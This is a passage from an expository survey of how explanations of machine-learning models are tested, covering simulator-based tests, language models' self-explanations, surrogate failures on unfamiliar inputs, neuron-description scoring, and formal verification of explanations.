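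The content of the explanations also had surprisingly little effect on the simulators' scores. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked the class "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another described the class only as the opposite of a concept with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". The simulators' average score was 0.712 with either method.

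Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly classify the texts themselves. The clearest case is the IMDB film reviews, where simulators that knew only the class names gave the true label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier on only about half of the reviews. Telling simulators to reproduce another classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most when the classes were emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator's own knowledge is less useful. The researchers acknowledge that these results do not prove the simulators ignored the explanations. Larger models, or models that reason before they answer, might make better use of the explanations.

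Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" is an obvious remedy, because the simulator then has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations, but it can reward explanations that merely name the class. The researchers tested this with an invented explanation that might link "Class 0" to the concept "surgeon", without any information about how the classifier recognises surgeons. It beat all six real methods for finding concepts, scoring 0.022 higher than the best of them and 0.138 higher than no explanation. When the simulators could see the real class names, the same explanation improved the score by only 0.002, which wasn't statistically significant. The simulators had apparently used it to learn what the labels meant and then classified the texts themselves. Banning the class names from explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because a synonym would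 also reveal the class.

A simulator can get a high raw score by knowing the task rather than the model. Uplift subtracts the score the simulator gets without the explanation, but it still includes any gain from labels that the explanation leaks.

### When the explanation is the model

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) designed a test, *ALMANACS*, that makes both shortcuts harder. They asked two language models, with three and seven billion parameters, yes-or-no questions that have no objectively correct answer, such as moral dilemmas, so knowing the truth couldn't help the simulator, GPT-4. For each prediction, they gave GPT-4 ten similar questions with the explained model's answers and explanations of those answers, but no explanation for the new question. The new questions also contained phrases that didn't appear in the earlier ones.

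The researchers measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual probability of a "yes", which is 0 for a perfect prediction. None of the four kinds of explanation they tested, which included the model's own reasoning and Integrated Gradients, reliably reduced the error. For the smaller model, the average divergence was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with each kind. For the larger model, it was 0.08 without explanations and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them.

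To test whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model it was predicting with a simple formula. The formula scored each of five phrases in a question, multiplied each score by a weight, and converted the sum into a probability. GPT-4's divergence was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of which phrases mattered most, and 0.16 with the weights themselves and the scores of the phrases in the earlier questions. GPT-4 can therefore use a good explanation, at least of a simple model.

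The most useful explanation was almost the entire formula, which anyone could work through by hand once they had the scores. The equivalent for a large model would be a copy of its weights. Mills and colleagues point out that an explanation method could provide just that, "enabling perfect simulation but minimal model comprehension". A computer with the copied weights would predict every output, apart from any randomness in how the model chooses its words, so coverage and precision would both be 100%.

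*Do Models Explain Themselves?* points out that people can predict hardly anything from a model's raw weights, even though no description of the model could be more accurate. A simulator that can run the weights would predict perfectly, so an explanation's score depends on who or what uses it. Mills and colleagues wanted a simulator that could use only explanations that people can read. GPT-4 without tools roughly meets that requirement, but a language model that can write and run programs doesn't, because it could load the weights and run them.

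They also compared GPT-4 with ten people, who each spent 40 hours predicting answers to some of the same questions. On the whole, no explanation method clearly helped the people either. But on questions about hiring, some explanations helped people and not GPT-4, and GPT-4 was better than people at almost every kind of prediction. So a language model's score is some evidence about which explanations are useless to people, but it doesn't measure how well people would do.

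### Models that explain themselves

Unlike LIME or a copy of the weights, a language model can explain its answer in ordinary language. In 2023, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* set out two standards for such explanations. In one example, GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said the opposite.

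One of the two standards is precision, measured here on related questions like the one about pork belly. The other is generality, which measures how varied those questions are and equals one minus their average similarity. "People don't eat meat" is more general than "Muslims don't eat pork" because it applies to more varied questions. An explanation could apply to a varied set of questions that make up a tiny share of everything users ask, so generality doesn't measure coverage. Both measures exclude questions to which the explanation implies no answer, which were about 41% of the questions that language models had written to fit the explanations.

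For yes-or-no questions that require several facts, average precision was about 80%. Precision was almost unrelated to generality, so broad explanations were about as likely as narrow ones to be right where they applied. Readers did follow the explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made models justify the answer they had rejected. But the study didn't measure how well readers would have predicted without any explanation. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly, so someone who knew the right answers could have predicted the models' answers to those questions 76% of the time without an explanation.

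Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, included this missing comparison. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions, for instance of a patient's age, chest pain and cholesterol, and asked 18 language models to decide whether the patient had heart disease. Five simulators then predicted the same model's decision about another record that differed in at most two features. They always saw the original decision, and saw the model's explanation of it only half the time. The researchers express the uplift as a share of the largest uplift possible:

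NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A_with and A_without are the simulators' accuracies with and without the explanation, and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 30%, because they remove 30% of the errors.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with an uplift of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and an NSG of 11% to 37%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because some models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, even a simulator that always predicted the model's most common answer to each question would have reached an NSG of only 78%, compared with the measured 36%.

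These averages hide large differences. The average NSG was 42.8% for decisions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, and on some datasets, some models' explanations had no clear benefit or even made predictions worse. About 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five simulators to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men.

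### What the uplift comes from

An uplift of this kind could mean that a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had made the same decision. Simulators did slightly worse with the replacements. The NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points across the five families, and for the GPT-5 family it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

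The gain fell consistently when another model wrote the explanation, but about nine-tenths of it remained. A likely reason is that models that diagnose heart disease in the same patient give similar medical reasons, and most models act on those reasons in similar cases. If so, the gain mainly shows that the explained model follows widely shared criteria. That is information about the model, since it might not have followed them, but providing it doesn't require insight into how this particular model works.

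*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports similar results. A model's step-by-step reasoning about one question on a passage raised the accuracy of predictions about another question on the same passage by 18 to 24 points, while short justifications written after the answer added only about 3 to 4 points. Reasoning by the language model Llama 3 raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the simulator predicted Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted other models. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore carried over to models that hadn't written the reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning included the observation that the passage never mentions such an office. The simulator correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer, but that prediction followed almost directly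 from the reasoning.

Mayne and colleagues compare a model's explanation of itself to a local surrogate such as LIME's. The comparison fits. Like a surrogate, the explanation usually doesn't state where it stops applying, which is a weakness. The researchers set the boundary themselves by changing at most two features. If records had nine features with four possible values each, for example, there would be 262,144 possible records, and only 351 of them would differ from a given record in one or two features. An uplift measured on those 351 is no evidence about the rest, although the researchers drew the same conclusions when they varied the limit.

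### Why two studies disagree

Six months later, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reported a much less favourable result from a different kind of test. The researchers looked for unexpected behaviour in language models' replies to real users' requests. In one case, Gemma 3 had to explain a short program that picks a random number, and it misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the program's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

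An automated investigator ran 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and asked simulators whether each claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were hard to dismiss because the investigator had chosen each edit as worth testing.

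Five simulators judged these claims with and without the model's own explanation of its behaviour. Explanations from two models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, did not help the simulators. The researchers then used the results of thousands of investigations to train both models to name the causes of their behaviour and describe experiments to prove them. The new explanations helped the weakest simulators and hurt the strongest. These explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and the strongest simulators could already predict well from the original conversation.

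This makes it difficult to treat uplift as a property of the explained model. The model, the explanations and the claims were the same for every simulator, yet the uplift was positive for some and negative for others. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations helped both language models used as simulators, but the average uplift was about 31 points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger, partly because the stronger one made fewer mistakes without explanations.

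Simulator strength can't fully explain why Mayne and colleagues found an uplift and Karvonen and colleagues didn't, however, because the untrained explanations in the later study didn't help even the weak simulators. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the different results, which seems plausible. A model that diagnoses heart disease from nine listed facts probably relies on familiar medical criteria, and its explanation can name them. But a model that misreads a program because of the parameter names probably doesn't mention them in its explanation, since it might not have made the mistake if it had noticed their effect. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, which would exclude many cases where widely shared criteria predict the model well.

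On this reading, the two results are compatible because self-explanations help predict ordinary decisions about similar cases, but not the surprising behaviour that people would most want an explanation to reveal. No study has yet tested this directly by giving the same simulators explanations from the same models for both kinds of behaviour.

The studies also disagree about self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict the effects of edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other model. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data. This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, because they compared explanations from models without this training, but it is a reason not to conclude much from a difference of a few points.

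### Evidence from inside the model

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether simulators do better with tools that read a model's internal activity, which might explain unexpected behaviour that the model itself can't. One tool answers questions about this activity, another describes it in words, and the third breaks it down into labelled features. None of them helped. Claude Opus 4.8, the simulator in the main tests, reached an AUC of 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the tool that describes the activity in words.

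The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The descriptions that the simulator had requested stated the cause explicitly for only three of 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

The researchers didn't let simulators change the prompt or the model's internal activity, since running the edited prompt would reveal the answer. This rule avoids the problem of copied weights, where the simulator predicts perfectly without learning anything. It also leaves the highest achievable score unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the model. A lack of uplift therefore doesn't show that an explanation left out something it could have included.

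### From language models back to people

Language models can also benefit from explanations that barely help people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* included a test in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of 14 questions out of 700. The two language models that made predictions improved much more, but the results aren't fully comparable. People had to guess every time, whereas the language models could apparently decline, so some of the models' improvement may come from answering more often.

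On the questions that people answered, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* had found much better agreement, with GPT-4 agreeing with people almost as often as they agreed with one another. But the task there was to decide what an explanation logically implied, which leaves less room for personal judgement than guessing what a model will do.

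The choice of follow-up questions affected people's results as well. Their accuracy rose by six points when the follow-up question included extra facts, but fell by two points when GPT-3.5 had written it. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, a far larger change than in their accuracy.

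## Tests on inputs the explanation does not cover

An applicant with a credit score of 720 and an income of $28,000 asks each of the two invented banks for $15,000. The first bank's officer follows the tree to a refusal, because the score is above 649 but the income isn't above $30,000. The officer could use the tree in the same way for any other applicant. The second bank's officer has only the rule that the network refuses applicants with scores of 649 or lower, which doesn't cover this applicant. That officer can abstain, extrapolate from the rule, or rely on general knowledge about lending.

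The officer can abstain, which avoids a wrong prediction but leaves them with no prediction. The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study abstained on more than half of the inputs after seeing one anchor. An officer who stretches the rule reasons that if a low score leads to refusal, a high score should lead to approval. The rule doesn't imply this, since the network may refuse many people with high scores for other reasons. An officer who falls back on knowledge of lending might notice that the loan is more than half of the applicant's yearly income and predict a refusal. Poché and colleagues suspect that language models also fall back on prior knowledge.

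Stretching the rule and relying on general knowledge lead to opposite predictions, and the explanation doesn't show which is right. If the network approves 70% of applicants with high scores, an officer who always stretches the rule will predict approval and be right about 70% of them. This accuracy would be the same if the rule about low scores were wrong, because it depends on how often the network approves applicants with high scores.

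The first officer can make mistakes too, as people did with Slack and colleagues' flow chart. But those are mistakes in following the tree, and they aren't more likely just because an applicant is unlike earlier ones.

The form of an explanation affects how sensibly people abstain from predicting. In a user study in *Beyond Attribution* (2024), people predicted whether an image classifier would give new images the same label as the original image. Their coverage was 3.0% higher and their precision 8.1% higher when explanations stated sufficient conditions for the label than when explanations scored the importance of concepts in the image.

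### How people stretch local explanations

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied what people without technical training learn about a whole model from many local explanations. They showed participants a table of 16 loan requests with a random forest's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Colours marked each feature's SHAP score. Participants could load other requests, or invent one and see the forest's estimate for it. Participants then described how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw their results. Forty people did this with a moderator and 107 alone online.

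In six questions, participants had to choose the 20-percentage-point band that contained the forest's estimate for one request. In the other two, they had to choose which of three requests had the highest or lowest estimate. On average, people with a moderator answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and people online answered 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing.

People also rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage. The online group's average rose from 4.33 after seeing only the forest's estimates to 4.75 after seeing the explanations. It was still 4.63 after the test, but fell to 3.64, below its starting point, once they saw their results. Chromik and colleagues call this an illusion of explanatory depth, a term from psychology for people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand something complicated until they have to explain it or use their knowledge.

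The forest used only seven features, five with two possible values, one with three and one with four, so it could receive only 384 different requests. A patient person could have listed its estimate for every one. The people under close observation looked for general patterns instead. One decided that credit history affected the estimate independently of the other features, then found a request that contradicted this. Some assumed that each feature moved the risk steadily in one direction, and called the model illogical when a feature didn't. Zhou and colleagues describe the same kind of generalization, from some words to all similar words.

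The study by Chromik and colleagues shows that people overestimated their understanding. It does not show whether the explanations improved their predictions, because everyone saw explanations before the test.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, examined the reasoning behind such mistakes more closely. They interviewed nine people about a neural network that had given a credit card customer, Alex, a score of 31 for a higher credit limit. Each participant saw SHAP scores, a counterfactual explanation, and curves showing how Alex's score would change if one feature changed. Participants answered the same four questions about each explanation, although no single explanation could answer all four.

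People usually read correctly what an explanation showed, but they rarely noticed when it lacked the information to answer a question. Four of the nine people used the SHAP scores to decide whether raising a feature would raise Alex's score, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unreliable. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation were the most important for the original score. All nine assumed that Alex's curves also applied to other customers.

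More information didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues showed people all three explanations, which together answered every question, and then let them use a chatbot that supplied more explanations on request. Some people took apparent agreement between two explanations as confirmation of their mistake. The researchers then built a chatbot that also told people why the explanation in front of them couldn't answer their question. In a study with 316 people, it significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported inferences. Nine interviews can't show how common each mistake is, but the larger study supports Mittelstadt and colleagues' view that people need to know a surrogate's limits as well as its content.

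A person who sees the whole model has less need to extend an explanation to inputs it does not cover. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results that people could generalise much better from transparent explanations than from post-hoc ones, and that they overestimated how far they could generalise from explanations based on Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates.

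### Surrogates away from their own inputs

A surrogate can safely be used on new inputs if it still agrees with the model on them, but tests of surrogates often don't check this. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, evaluates a new kind of local surrogate on 50,000 synthetic inputs, all within a chosen radius of the original. *ExplainReduce* (2025) goes slightly further. Its instability measure applies each surrogate to the nearest neighbours of the input it explains and averages the errors. But those neighbours come from the same dataset, so a surrogate can be stable by this measure and still fail on a new kind of input.

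Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested a surrogate on data unlike the training data. He trained a small neural network to predict Californian house prices, using only homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution, and trained a linear surrogate to imitate it. He measured their agreement by

R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

which is 1 if the surrogate g always matches the network f. R² was about 0.65 on homes from the middle of the distribution and almost the same on the 10% with the highest incomes. On the 10% with the lowest incomes, it fell to 0.289.

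Eshbaugh attributes the fall to the network behaving more nonlinearly on low-income homes. However, R² is also lower for a group where the network's outputs vary less, even if the surrogate's errors are the same size. R² alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed, so the surrogate may not have failed as badly as a score of 0.289 implies.

On the high-income homes, the surrogate agreed with the network about as well as before, but the network became much worse at predicting real prices. The network's typical error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, while the surrogate's was 0.841, so the surrogate was closer to the real prices than the network it imitated. Someone who checked the surrogate against real prices would have learned little about how well it predicted the network.

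These figures come from one linear surrogate for a whole network, so they don't apply to LIME. But the surrogate's score on ordinary homes did not show that its agreement with the network would fall at one end of the income range but not the other.

### Simplified versions of a network's internals

The most detailed evidence about new inputs comes from a different kind of simplification. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified part of a network's internal calculations and compared the result with the original. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. In a string that begins "([]{}", for instance, the next closing bracket has to be a round one. They tested the models on closing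 brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

The models had two layers. The first seemed to calculate how deeply nested each position was, and the second seemed to use this depth to find the most recent bracket still open. To do so, it compared positions using lists of 32 numbers, called queries and keys, and gave most attention to the position that matched best.

Friedman and colleagues collected these lists from 1,000 training strings and found the directions in which the lists varied most. They kept only the first few directions and left the other parts of the model unchanged. They also tried sorting the lists into clusters and replacing each list with the centre of its cluster. Researchers often simplify networks in these ways to see what the networks are doing.

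Even when reduced from 32 dimensions to four, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data filled with different types of bracket. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The two models also agreed less on strings nested more deeply than any in the training data, which the original got right about 75% of the time. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

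The remaining dimensions preserved coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but blurred the exact depth. On familiar patterns, this was usually enough to find the right bracket. The researchers had also chosen the dimensions using strings with at most ten levels of nesting, so they may have discarded dimensions that matter only for deeper strings.

Another simplification made the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues changed the second layer to give all its attention to the best match instead of spreading some over other brackets. This version was faithful to the original on every test except the one with deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. There, the original sometimes gave most attention to the right bracket but still predicted wrongly because it gave too much to others. Anyone who used the simplified version to predict the original would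 have expected the original to succeed in some cases where it failed.

The researchers also trained larger models on a more practical task, predicting the next character in Java functions with at most three levels of brackets. These models had four layers with four attention heads each, and the researchers simplified one head at a time. When the original model predicted a character correctly, the simplified model matched it consistently more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. But the match was no worse on Java functions with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket, so losing some information about depth matters less.

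The gap between familiar and unfamiliar languages was largest for predictions that depend on one precise step, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. One head seemed to specialise in copying earlier words. When the researchers simplified it, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

None of these simplified models is a local surrogate. They keep most of the original model's computation, and a person couldn't run them by hand in reasonable time, so the size of the gaps can't be used to estimate how badly LIME or an anchor would do on new inputs. For those methods too, though, near-perfect agreement on familiar inputs can coexist with frequent disagreement on new ones. The argument with two models showed that this is possible in principle, and here it happened in ordinary trained networks. The results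 on familiar strings also didn't indicate whether a simplified model would do better or worse than the original on new strings.

A network's internals can help predict its behaviour on new inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared many trained models on two tasks, one with brackets and one with English questions. Certain attention patterns on familiar data predicted which models would apply a hierarchical rule to unseen data, even where causal tests suggested that the patterns worked against that rule. However, the patterns predicted the kind of rule a model follows rather than its output for a particular input, and the prediction relied on a correlation across many similar models whose behaviour on the unseen data the researchers could measure.

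Researchers who have samples of the new inputs can sometimes repair an explanation. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied explainers that break a network's internal activity into learned features. In a small network, the features described this activity less accurately as the inputs moved away from the training data. Adjusting the features to fit the network's activity on the new data kept the error almost constant. For the language model GPT-2 Small, the adjustment needed only about 2,000 unlabelled samples of that activity and half a second of computation. Because the adjustment requires samples of the new inputs, it can't help with inputs that nobody has anticipated. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant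 challenge for current interpretability methods.

### Explanations of single neurons

An explanation can also look better than it is when the test leaves out ordinary but infrequent inputs. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions, such as "days of the week", of about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word in a set of excerpts, then correlating the predictions with the real responses. This is a simulation test in which the simulator predicts one neuron's activity instead of the model's output.

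Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8, a level that only 0.6% of the neurons reached. They generated sentences containing words that fit each description and searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron but didn't fit. The neurons responded to 64% of the words that fit their descriptions. For example, the neuron described as responding to days of the week did so in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. Of the words that activated the neurons, only 50% fit the descriptions.

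The high scores are possible because GPT-4's test used only ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the description "years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of the years it names, but the five strongest excerpts will all contain "2000". Only a random excerpt with "2001" could reveal the mistake. If a share q of excerpts contains "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is

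1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q.

If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", this probability is only 0.05%. The description would almost certainly get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way their descriptions suggested. In one example, the model completes the phrase "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for the year 2000 should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, changing the neurons selected by their descriptions had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen neurons. The exception was neurons for numbers. Changing these had more effect than changing random ones, but much less than changing neurons selected by their measured responses.

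The choice of metric can hide the same kind of error. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) simulated an ideal neuron that responds to exactly one concept, then removed half of the concept's labels. If the neuron responds to one input in a thousand, this lowers recall, the share of the neuron's responses that the labels capture, by 0.50. But it lowers accuracy by only 0.0005, because the neuron responds to almost none of the inputs. Precision doesn't fall, since the remaining labels are still correct.

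The order of the examples in a test set can give away the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) noticed that OpenAI's files listed the five strongest excerpts for each neuron first. A rule that ignored the descriptions and predicted activity in only the first five excerpts reached an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 with the descriptions. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, but it still shows that a simulator could have scored better than GPT-4 using only the order of the excerpts.

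The descriptions did help with prediction in another test Chen built, which used ordinary text cut at random points. This removed the clue that a feature's strongest response usually comes in the middle of an excerpt. A different simulator predicted the activity of 49 learned features in GPT-2 Small with an average correlation of 0.331 from the correct descriptions, but only 0.013 after Chen shuffled them. The comparison with shuffled descriptions is needed because a raw score could also come from clues in the test.

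### When familiar inputs are enough

For some purposes, failures on unfamiliar inputs matter little, because deployed systems mostly receive inputs like those they have received before. Suppose that 0.1% of applicants are unlike any in the tests, and that an explanation predicts the bank's decisions correctly for 95% of the others. Even if it is wrong about every unfamiliar applicant, the overall error rate rises only from 5% to about 5.1%. A bank that wants to estimate next month's refusals can ignore the difference. The results for deeply nested Java and high-income homes also show that agreement doesn't always fall on unfamiliar inputs.

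An input can be familiar and still not be covered by the explanation. The average anchor in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments left most of the ordinary test data uncovered. Appealing to familiar inputs therefore works better for a surrogate of the whole model, or for a large collection of rules, than for a single local explanation.

Averages also don't show that some mistakes do more harm than others. If a wrong prediction about an unfamiliar applicant does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the 0.1% in the example accounts for about 95% of the expected harm. Rare inputs matter most when one mistake can be disastrous, as when a hospital relies on a model to choose a drug and a patient has an unusual combination of illnesses. They also matter when a system makes so many decisions that rare cases affect many people. A model that decides ten million cases a day will receive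 a one-in-100,000 case about a hundred times daily.

The set of familiar inputs can also change. The bank may start lending to students, or applicants who learn about the rule may find ways to raise their scores to 650. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a developer can also build a model that looks acceptable on the inputs an explainer probes but behaves differently on others.

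The first bank's officer can look for problems before an unusual applicant arrives. None of the tree's three questions is about savings, so the officer can see that the tree would refuse a retired millionaire with no income, and can ask whether the bank wants that. The second bank could find a similar refusal by running its network on the right applicant, but somebody would have to think of that applicant first.

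## What could certify that a model is transparent

The second bank could ask its engineers for a guarantee instead of waiting for an applicant who shows where the rule fails. A certificate is evidence that guarantees a stated property of a model, within a stated error and over stated inputs. As proof of transparency, engineers might certify that a surrogate agrees with the network on inputs like those in a sample, that it agrees on every input in a stated domain, or that a person can work through the network itself. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs a different kind of evidence.

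### Agreement on inputs like those in a sample

Suppose a surrogate is wrong about a share e of the inputs in some population. The probability that it matches the network on n independent random inputs from that population is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1% and n is 300, this is 0.049. An engineer who finds no disagreement in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When n is large, this upper limit is close to 3/n. Someone who predicts all 20 outputs in a simulation test correctly has shown only, at the same confidence level, that their error rate on such inputs is below about 14%.

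The bound applies only to the distribution that the inputs came from, and only if nobody used those inputs to choose the surrogate. The second condition matters in practice. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), Somani searched a Transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2 for circuits, parts of a network that can do a task on their own. One circuit for closing brackets was exact on the prompts used to select it but failed on 9 of 256 new ones. The circuit from another search, which used 512 prompts, failed on 1 of 256. A later circuit for closing quotation marks failed on 1 of 512.

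Rare inputs are a more serious problem. Suppose that one applicant in a million is a retired millionaire with no income, and the surrogate is wrong about all of them. A test with 300 random applicants has a 0.03% chance of including one. Even a test with a million would miss them 37% of the time, and the engineers would need about three million for a 95% chance of including one. If they already suspected a problem with retired millionaires, they could test a few directly, but random sampling is unlikely to catch errors on rare types of input that nobody has thought of.

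### Agreement on every input in a domain

When a domain is small, an engineer can run the model on every possible input. The random forest that Chromik and colleagues showed to their participants had only 384 possible inputs, so testing them all would show whether a surrogate always matches it. Larger domains require a way to reason about many inputs at once.

In 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, did this for anchors. They trained small neural networks on the same kinds of income, loan and rearrest data as Ribeiro and colleagues. The networks' weights and the outputs of their internal layers were all −1 or 1, which makes it possible to translate a whole network into a logical formula. The researchers added the anchor's conditions to the formula, so that each solution was an input the anchor covers. The anchor's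 precision is then

(solutions where the network gives the anchor's output) / (all solutions).

They computed anchors for 300 inputs from each dataset. The precision reported by the anchor algorithm averaged above 0.99. The table shows the average gap between the counts and the reported figures, first for all covered inputs and then for those that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the anchor.

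| Data | Average gap, all covered inputs | Average gap, nearby covered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Rearrest | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Income | 0.34 | 0.20 |

So on the income data, the typical anchor was correct for about 65% of the inputs it covered, not 99%. These figures are estimates, because exact counting was infeasible even for networks with about 25 neurons per layer. The software guaranteed with 80% probability that each count was within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, although its errors in practice are usually around 4%.

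Much of the gap may come from a difference in distribution. The anchor algorithm fills in the free features with values from the data, while the count gives every combination of values the same weight, including combinations that no real person has. The gap therefore doesn't show that the algorithm estimated its own precision badly. A bank that cares about real applicants could reasonably prefer the algorithm's figure, but it should not present that figure as a fact about all the inputs the rule covers.

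If the claim is that a rule never fails, the choice of weights no longer matters. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) tested anchors against this standard, using logical reasoning on boosted tree models. On four of five datasets, between 80.5% and 99.7% of the anchors had at least one exception in the input space. On the fifth, which concerned loans, only 3.0% did. An exception doesn't refute an anchor claimed to have a precision of 0.95, but it means the anchor can't be used as a guarantee that the rule always holds.

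Other researchers build explanations that have no exceptions from the start. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, call a set of features sufficient for an input x if fixing those features at their values in x keeps the model's output class the same, however the other features vary within a distance ε of x. In their example, a network receives the input (0, 1, 1) and gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. To check whether the second and third inputs are sufficient, they let the first take any value from 0 to 1 and work out the range of each score. Class 1 stays between 15 and 22, and class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 therefore scores higher for every value of the first input in that range, so the second and third inputs are sufficient.

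This check takes a lot of computation for large networks. It is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. To find a set from which no feature can be dropped, the standard procedure starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels requires 784 checks. Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike and tracking the error this introduces. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is then provably sufficient for the original.

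*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that the best explanations of this type were hard to compute for networks with more than tens of nonlinear units. The paper works with an image classifier that has about 230,000. At that size, the verifier often runs out of time. The usual response is to count every unresolved pixel as part of the explanation, which made the explanation for one handwritten digit cover much of the image. De Palma and colleagues instead sort the pixels into those that provably don't matter, those where they found a change that alters the output, and those they couldn't resolve.

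Such guarantees can have a precision of 1 but almost no coverage. A proof about a set of pixels applies only to images in which those pixels have exactly the same values, and a person will rarely see another such image. Proofs take much less computation when a model is built from simple parts. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) explains models that add up the outputs of small networks, one for each feature, and its method needs a number of checks that grows only logarithmically with the number of features. However, the paper states that the underlying queries "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models".

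### Turning an understanding of a model into a proof

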